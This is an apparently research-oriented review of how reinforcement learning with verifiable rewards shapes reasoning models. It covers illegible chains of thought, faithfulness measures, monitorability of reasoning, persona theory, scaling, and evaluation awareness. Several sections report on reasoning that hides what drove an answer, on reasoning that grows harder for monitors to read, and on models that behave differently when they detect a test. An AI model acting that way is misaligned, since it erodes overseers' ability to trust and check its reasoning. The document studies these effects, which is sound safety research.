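Reasoning looks human at the start of RLVR because the model learned to write from human text. With an outcome reward alone, the push formula gives no push on average to an odd phrase that neither helps nor harms the answer, because rollouts that contain it succeed as often as the rest. But in any one batch, the phrase may happen to appear in more correct rollouts than wrong ones, and GRPO gives credit to every token in the correct ones. Over thousands of steps, these chance pushes can add up. A KL penalty can limit this drift, but R1-Zero's was too weak to hold the model to its original style.

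Odd wording can also bring a real advantage. If developers penalise long answers, a shorthand that does the same work in fewer tokens earns more. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* tested this and other pressures in small GRPO experiments on R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The length experiments used this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |target length − actual length|

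An answer that misses the target length by 500 tokens loses a full point, the same penalty as for a wrong answer. With a target of 50 tokens for every problem, the larger model mostly stopped calculating and learned to write exactly 50 tokens. When the researchers lowered the target gradually and penalised small misses less, answers shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The text was still mostly readable, and they never obtained a shorthand that worked.

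More random sampling did produce gibberish. With a temperature of 1.5 and a bonus for entropy, the smaller model wrote more and more stray words, such as "Schedulers", while its accuracy on grade-school problems held steady or rose. The steps it needed still appeared in plain English between the stray words, so it had apparently learned to ignore them. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for moving away from the reference. The models often solved the problem normally, then added a long tail of repeated characters, which was an easy way to differ from the reference. The researchers caution that a longer run might teach a model to use such text.

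### Language mixing in R1-Zero

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek-AI attributes this to the pretrained model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two. When training R1, the company added another term to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the target language is English and 450 of a rollout's 500 words are in English, the rollout gets 0.9 for language. The 0.1 loss can matter as much as the full point for a correct answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are correct and well formatted, and half score 1.0 for language while half score 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong.

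*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as RL went on. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower. This drop doesn't show that mixing languages helps a model reason, because any additional reward makes the updates depend less on correctness, which could lower scores even if the mixing was useless.

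DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned R1's base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. R1's readable reasoning therefore can't show what outcome rewards produce by themselves.

### Measuring illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper, used GPT-4o to score several models' reasoning on hard science questions, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, the RL-trained QwQ 3.78 and the distilled R1 models about 3.3, according to the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*. This order suggests that reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to read, since the distilled models were not themselves trained with it.

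R1's score depended on which company hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test with the same code, 100 questions and three samples per question, but on a different hosting service.

| Test of R1 | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original host | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| New host | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

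(The remaining answers were partly correct.) On the questions where the original reasoning averaged 7 or more, R1 got 78% wrong on the original host and 48% wrong on the new one. The original host probably misconfigured the model. The paper's author accepted this and added that the judge sometimes marked down text that was legible but hard to follow. The same problems may affect the other models' scores, so the models' ranking is weak evidence about training.

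Researchers should therefore check that a hosted model reaches its published accuracy before they measure its legibility. They also need a better measure than one judge's opinion. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the limits of such judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* proposes testing whether a weaker model can use the reasoning. Researchers can also list the tokens in the RL model's reasoning that are least probable under the base model, which shows where the wording has moved away from the original style.

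The strangest examples come from OpenAI's models. *How AI is learning to think in secret* quotes a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which o3 writes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the models' reasoning as in ordinary web text. The discussion also cites Apollo's finding that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's share. The non-Latin words often made sense as substitutes for English ones.

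Participants in that discussion disagree about whether outcome rewards cause this kind of drift by default. Some think they do, and that other companies' models write tidy reasoning because their developers trained it to be tidy. Anthropic's models, for example, learned from reasoning that the company had at one time rewarded directly. Others reply that no other company's models write like o3, even though some probably had more reinforcement learning, so o3's style may come from its starting text or a flaw in its training. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training to settle this. A researcher who worked on the September 2025 paper reports that o3's vocabulary had already drifted before its later safety training, but that its extreme repetition of words came almost entirely from that training.

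### Testing whether the model uses the unreadable parts

The most direct test is to delete the illegible passages and make the model answer from what is left. If accuracy falls, the passages may have helped the model answer. The 2025 paper's author still thinks the experiments show that models get some use out of illegible text. But deletion also makes the reasoning shorter and leaves gaps in it, which could lower accuracy by itself. Deleting the same amount of readable text elsewhere would control for this.

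The paper also tested, without deleting anything, whether more legible samples were more often correct, using 100 samples for each of 100 questions. Overall, legibility had very little correlation with correctness, although it seemed to help on some questions and hurt on others. An investigator could also have another model rewrite the odd passages in plain English, then let the RL model continue from the rewritten version. If accuracy holds up, the original wording contributed nothing beyond its plain meaning.

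### Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model may choose C because of the note, then write a clear derivation of C that never mentions the note. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning can make a model seem more transparent than it is, even where it improves the answers.

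To see how RLVR affects faithfulness, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define two measures. For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to its eventual answer:

causal importance = average over cut-off points k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

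pₖ is the probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and at most 1 when measured in bits. If the probability is 0.9 at every point, the score is 0, because the model could have given its answer without the reasoning. If it is 0.1 at three of four points and 0.9 at the last, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 and 0, and the score is about 0.40.

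The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. This test is hard to pass when the reasoning refers to the numbers in a question without repeating them.

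They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, for example, the model wrote out slopes and intersections and used them. On matrix puzzles, its accuracy could improve while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For the puzzles where both measures ended near zero, training the model to answer without writing any reasoning worked about as well or better. RLVR had taught the model to solve those puzzles within its layers, and the reward did not require the written steps to match that computation.

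Puzzles that scored high before training tended to score high afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. A small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RLVR raised both measures, and they kept rising during RLVR. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them without lowering accuracy. But *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell during RL in models that take images as well as text, and that a reward for consistent reasoning could make training collapse onto shortcuts.

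*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares released models and reaches the opposite conclusion. RL training for reasoning was the strongest predictor of faithfulness in its sample, although Grok and Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. However, released models differ in many other ways. Also, one of the paper's main examples is a version of R1 with 32 billion parameters. R1 itself has 671 billion, so this must be a distilled model, which learned by imitation.

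In another common test, researchers change a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites work by Jia and Mu in which answers followed a corrupted step less often after training for reasoning. The model may rely less on what it writes, or it may have learned to check its work and reject false steps, as RL-trained models did with an irrelevant step that researchers inserted into their solutions. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator has to read the reasoning and see whether the model corrects the step or continues as if it weren't there.

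### How much a monitor can learn from the reasoning

Developers also use written reasoning for oversight, by having another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which this works. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured it during RLVR in two small models that had already learned to write long reasoning. They added hints to questions and had a monitor model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer:

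monitorability = share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared

If the monitor catches 60% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.54. The results depended on the training data:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types mixed | +0.15 | +0.09 |
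| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably slightly overstated, because choosing the best of several noisy checkpoints produces an apparent gain even if nothing has changed. Capability and monitorability often moved in different directions. Where monitorability rose, the models' output became less varied and attention to the prompt increased, while attention from the answer to the reasoning often decreased. The reasoning may therefore have mentioned the hint more often without affecting the answer more.

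According to Xiong and colleagues, OpenAI's December 2025 study by Guan and colleagues also found early improvement, then a plateau or decline as training continued. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company saw no evidence of a hidden code in it. Reinforcement learning could be a cause, and so could Astra's architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each token.

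Training may be able to restore lost monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened the link between reasoning and output in three models, then trained the models to make their reasoning and output more informative about each other. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability.

### Whether unreadable reasoning counts against persona selection

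Critics of the persona selection model sometimes cite unreadable reasoning as evidence against it. They argue that if training only chose among characters learned from human text, the reasoning should still look like something a person would write. On this view, reasoning that no person would write shows that reinforcement learning has done more than choose a character. Light training might still resemble selection because it rewards traits such as care, and the difference would appear only under stronger training pressure.

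Marks and colleagues leave open whether their theory predicts that the reasoning will stay readable. It does if the model treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts, since those are part of the character's behaviour. But the model may instead treat the reasoning as a calculation for working out what the Assistant will say. The reasoning would then be like a novelist's working notes, which don't have to be in any character's voice, and it could become unreadable while the Assistant stayed the same.

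This reply makes the theory harder to test, because the theory now fits both readable and unreadable reasoning. Testing it would require independent evidence of how the model treats the text. Researchers could measure the model's activations along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, during the reasoning and again during the answer. If the activations are near the Assistant's end only during the answer, the reply becomes more plausible.

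The critics' argument also requires unreadable text that no human would write and that the model needs. Mixed languages and shorthand don't meet the first condition, because bilingual people mix languages, most people use shorthand in private notes, and a model could have learned both from human writing. In one respect, R1-Zero's reasoning moved towards human habits during training. Its count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, though longer answers probably explain part of the increase. Stray words that don't affect the model's answer aren't evidence of a new way of thinking either. OpenAI could use the deletion and rewriting tests to look for text in o3 that meets both conditions, but outside researchers can't, because the company hasn't released the model's weights.

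## Testing whether the effects last as training grows

Researchers have found most of the internal changes described so far in small models, often after only a few hundred training steps. Companies train much larger models for much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. A change that appears after 600 steps could keep growing with more training, or later training could undo it.

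### What it means for an effect to last

Training can grow in four ways. A run can have more steps, start from a larger model, cover more varied tasks, or come before further training of another kind. In each case, the investigator can measure an effect as a difference:

effect = measure in the trained model − same measure in a comparison model

Suppose a base model answers "I don't know" to 30% of unanswerable questions, and after 500 steps of RL the rate is 10%, an effect of −20 percentage points. If the rate is still about 10% after 5,000 steps, the effect has persisted. A rate of 28% would mean the effect has faded, and 45% would mean it has reversed.

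The investigator should compare a larger model with its own baseline. If it answers 50% of the questions with some form of "I don't know" before RLVR and 30% afterwards, the effect is again −20 points, even though the smaller model started at 30%. To test the effect of more varied training tasks, the investigator should add other tasks while keeping the amount of mathematics the same. Otherwise, the effect may be weaker only because the model trained on less mathematics.

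To test whether an effect of RL lasts through later training, it is best to compare the RL model with a copy of the base model that goes through the same later training. For example, if the base model admits ignorance on 30% of the questions and the RL model on 10%, the effect is −20 percentage points. If the copy and the RL model both admit ignorance on 40% after later training, that training has erased the effect. Comparing the RL model with the original base model would give +10 points, so the effect would seem to have reversed.

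### Longer runs

The best-known test of longer training is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025). Khatri and colleagues report that it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and that the training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. If that is right, Yue and colleagues' finding that RLVR adds no new reasoning may hold only for shorter runs.

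*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains why ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps. The influence of the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference. Leaving out clipping, the update gives each sampled token this weight:

ρA + β × (reference probability / current probability − 1)

Suppose β is 0.0001, but training has cut a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.00001. When the model samples that token, the penalty term is 0.0001 × 9,999, or about +1. This pushes the token's probability up as strongly as an advantage of +1 would. ProRL avoids the stall by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model, much as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps for R1-Zero.

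The KL penalty can't explain every plateau, because Khatri and colleagues trained without one and their runs also levelled off. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also lists DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as successful recipes without a KL penalty.

In a separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They split the training into eight consecutive runs and changed the setup between most of them. When coding scores fell sharply near the end of the first run, they reset the reference model and the optimizer, and the scores recovered. In the third run, answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, so they added a penalty for answers that didn't end properly. They later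 doubled the number of rollouts per problem, and finally the token limit.

Comparing the first and last checkpoints would therefore show the combined effect of longer training and several changes to the training. For example, a feature for ending an answer might grow because of the new penalty rather than because of the extra steps.

The final model scored 14.7 points higher than its starting model on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. But part of the gain on puzzles came from format. The starting model put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for a tag, so even its answers to simple arithmetic were marked wrong. Such a model can score zero at pass@k for any k, so an evaluator could mistake learning the tag for a new ability. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made little progress. *Scaling Up RL* reports average scores over 16 samples but not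 pass@k at large k, so its results can't show whether the starting model would have solved the same problems with more attempts.

The starting model had also been distilled from R1, so anything the long run drew out of it could have come from R1 as easily as from pretraining. In Yang's comparison, only ProRL v2, the successor to ProRL, might have gone noticeably beyond its base model, and only if the base model's unfinished answers count as failures. Long training may extend what a model can do, but format, token limits and distillation could each explain part of the evidence.

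### Where performance levels off

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance grows with computing time. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the training dataset and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the computing time so far. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the pass rate is 0.45 after 2,000 hours, 0.54 after 4,000, 0.58 after 8,000 and 0.595 after 16,000, so the last 8,000 hours add little more than one percentage point.

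The study's longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The method also worked for a much larger model and for a run that combined mathematics with code.

When an RLVR run stops improving, the base model may still have abilities that the run failed to reach, because the level at which it plateaus depends on the whole training recipe. In the experiments, computing the last layer's outputs with 32 bits instead of 16 raised that level from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the finished recipe. Allowing longer answers also raised the level.

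The study measured only the models' performance, not what changed inside them. A smooth curve could come from old mechanisms steadily strengthening or from many new ones appearing at different times, since an average over 1,000 problems would hide each sudden gain. The curve also describes only problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems of this kind kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving.

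### How the starting model limits the gains

Nobody fully knows what is in a real model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell what a long RL run added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo from other quantities, which each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right, so lucky guesses can't explain their pass@k results.

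On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The model could solve some of the problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, so these were at the edge of its competence. Training on them raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

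Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the pass@k dispute tested different kinds of tasks. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while studies that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining covers little. This explanation is plausible, but the result for short problems was partly inevitable because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise.

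The gains on long problems don't require a new mechanism either, because making old steps more reliable can produce what looks like a new ability. Take an invented example in which errors are independent and a model gets each operation right 70% of the time. It solves 10-operation problems in 2.8% of attempts, so its pass@128 is about 97%. It solves 20-operation problems in only 0.08% of attempts, for a pass@128 of about 10%. If training raises the accuracy of each operation to 85%, pass@128 on the 20-operation problems rises to 99%.

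Another experiment tested how much of a setting a model must see in pretraining before RL can extend its skills to that setting. The researchers pretrained models on word problems in one setting and included a second setting only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. For these models, 1% was about 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether a large model would need the same percentage or the same number of tokens.

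Many developers also use mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model still learns to predict text, but from data closer to the tasks it will face. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. An investigator who compares the model before mid-training with the final one would attribute to RL whatever mid-training added.

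*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar dependence in full-sized models. Qwen models kept improving for a long time on mathematics and science, which their pretraining covers well, and learned even from few examples or noisy rewards. Llama models soon stopped improving, and so did Qwen models on graph problems. The models that stopped early often reached right answers through reasoning that didn't support those answers. More training steps can therefore have different effects in two models of the same size, and a long run on one model family is weak evidence about another.

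### Larger models and more varied tasks

Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This may be because a larger model has more useful behaviour for RLVR to strengthen, but it could also be because a larger model is better at learning new behaviour.

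Evidence from inside the models is limited. Du and colleagues saw formatting features grow in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the effect persisted over a modest range. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, steering recovered less of the RL gain on MATH-500 in the two larger pretrained models than in the two smaller ones. RLVR may build more in larger models, or a small set of steering vectors may be too crude for them. Repeating the experiment with more vectors would help distinguish between these explanations.

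Most of the evidence on training with more varied tasks concerns scores. The joint run on mathematics and code improved predictably on both, and the NVIDIA model trained on five kinds of task was competitive with specialists in mathematics and code. Traits and written reasoning seem more sensitive to the mix of tasks. Monitorability rose or fell depending on the type of training data, and adding varied characters to the prompts reversed a decline in role-playing. A trait change found after training on mathematics alone may therefore not appear in a model trained on many tasks.

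### Forgetting and later training

Researchers know more about how RLVR affects a model's earlier abilities than about how later training affects what the model learned from RLVR. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and coding. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. The scores of SFT models that did equally well on the new task fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

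The KL divergence between the base and trained models' outputs on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting, explaining 71% of the variation among the language models. The researchers compared it with many alternatives in a toy image task, where it explained 96% of the variation, while the size of the weight changes explained 34–58% and the size of the activation changes 52–55%. An investigator therefore can't reliably judge how much a model has forgotten from how much its activations have changed.

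The toy task shows why RL stays closer to the base model. A network sees a handwritten digit and only has to get its parity right, so for a 4 it may name any even digit. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "2" and 0.2 for odd digits. Removing the odd answers and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 from the starting probabilities. SFT with "2" as the label every time gives a divergence of ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, although both networks always get the parity right. RL tends towards the nearer solution because it reweights the network's own answers. When the researchers chose the SFT labels to give the nearest correct solution, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL.

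*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on a reward without a KL penalty can lead to catastrophic forgetting, which seems to conflict with the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues. The reward doesn't depend on the base model, so a solution far from that model scores the same as one close to it. But the warning concerns what the objective allows, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured where fairly small runs ended up. They note that RL on language models is too expensive to run easily to convergence, and that the behaviour of frontier models is unknown. A run that lasts thousands of steps and resets the reference model several times could move much further from its base.

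Benchmark scores can also stay steady while a model's traits fade. Khursheed and colleagues found that a model's preference for America was weaker after RL on bug fixing, and none of the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* would detect a change like that.

Whether RLVR's own effects survive later training is largely unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't train their RL models on something else afterward to check whether the new skill remained. The nearest evidence is the resistance to bad medical advice in Jagadeesh and colleagues' model, but they rewarded traits directly.

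An investigator could test whether an effect of RLVR lasts by fine-tuning the base and RL models on the same unrelated text and measuring the effect at intervals. If the effect disappears, the investigator could run a short second round of RLVR. If the behaviour then returns within a few steps, the fine-tuning probably suppressed the underlying mechanism but left it intact.

### Agency outside a persona

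The scale of training also matters for the idea that an AI assistant is a character the model learned from text. Marks and colleagues ask whether all of a model's agency belongs to such characters. They define agency as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. Reinforcement learning can create agency without a human character to copy, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from random weights.

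They give two reasons why language models might still rely on personas: post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to learn what post-training rewards. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, because more training gives a model more opportunity to learn agency from scratch. They cite work by Donoway and colleagues, in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch, as evidence that models can learn new abilities after pretraining.

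They are less sure how scale affects the argument from ease of learning. Training a model to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings might reward behaviour that it could not get from any character in its pretraining text. But pretraining data now contains a lot of text about earlier AI assistants, which gives later models a character to adapt.

Agency outside a persona could start small. In one example, a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system as a whole then pursues engagement, even though no single character has that goal.

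Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues say they did not find their theory any worse at predicting behaviour. They present this as an intuition, which is useful because they work closely with these models. But they had no measure that would have revealed a gradual decline in the theory's accuracy, and they think it could become much less useful in future.

One of their experiments could provide such a measure. They wrote a user message in which a coin toss decides between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it dislikes, then had the model continue the message. In one case, the model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many versions, the pretrained model gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's message, which the Assistant wasn't supposed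 to be writing. Repeating the test throughout an RL run would show when this effect begins and whether it grows, though the cause could still be a persona that influences text outside the Assistant's turns.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which can distort any comparison of traits. A September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI RL run.

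A rise in awareness of this size can make a model look better behaved even if its character doesn't change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be about 9.8% at 2% awareness and about 8.4% at 20.6%. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment showing that behaviour can depend on such awareness. In it, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents that said it added certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

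A model that writes longer reasoning has more chances to mention that it is being tested, so it may do so more often without being more likely to recognise a test. To check, an investigator can give every checkpoint the same test prompts and real requests, and measure how well the two can be told apart from its activations. If they can already be told apart in the base model, RLVR may only have made the model more likely to mention or use what it had detected.

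### What researchers have measured in long runs

| Run | Model size | Length | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-difficulty study | 1.5 billion | 58 steps | Features at a middle layer |
| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 600 steps | Features, mainly at a late layer |
| Xiong and colleagues | Two small models | 800 steps | Monitorability and attention |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5 billion | 16,000 GPU-hours | Scores, answer length, entropy and KL |
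| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | 7,400 steps | Pass rate |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | 10,400 steps | Scores; Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights |

The feature studies stop long before the longest runs do, although steps aren't equal in size because each run used its own number of rollouts per step. Du and colleagues, however, extended one run by 2,000 steps, and accuracy kept rising after the format was almost perfect. The features that matter late in training may therefore differ from those that grew early.

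Wu and colleagues tracked the weights of two models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, through PPO training. The share of weights that had changed kept growing, while accuracy went up and down. Rounding could account for some of that growth, and it is unclear from this result whether training was creating new mechanisms or still adjusting old ones.

Most available comparisons of frontier models examine the model only before and after all of its post-training. Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders and emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, therefore can't isolate the effects of RLVR or show how the changes developed.

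### A study that could settle the question

A better study would follow one model through several thousand training steps without changing the rewards, the data or the token limit. It should start from a purely pretrained model that already formats its answers correctly when given a few examples. The researchers would save a checkpoint every few steps for the first 50 steps, when most of the growth in Du's features occurred, and every 100 steps after that.

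The researchers would then run every checkpoint on the same collection of right and wrong solutions, with text from both early and late in the run. They would train a shared dictionary on equal amounts of data from all the checkpoints, at several layers, and a second dictionary from a different random start. They would also teach one copy of the model an invented rule and check whether the method finds it, to measure how often the dictionaries miss something new.

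At fixed intervals, researchers would ablate the features that had grown most and steer both the base model and the current checkpoint along them. At the same checkpoints, they would measure confidence, admissions of ignorance, sycophancy and evaluation awareness, with and without a note that a program will grade the answer. Repeating the run would show which changes are consistent, and a run with random rewards would show which ones don't depend on rewarding correct answers.

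The researchers would also copy the base model and an early, a middle and a late checkpoint for later fine-tuning. They could repeat a shorter version of the experiment with a larger model and with a wider mix of tasks to cover the other kinds of growth.

If RLVR mainly strengthens existing mechanisms, steering the base model should keep reproducing most of the behaviour, and causally active features with no counterpart in the base model should remain about as rare as the method's false positives. If long training builds new mechanisms, these features should become more common than false positives and keep increasing, and ablating them should remove a growing share of the gain. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their study, which included many runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. A main run, a repeat and a random-reward control of that length would take 48,000 GPU-hours,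 not counting the internal measurements.
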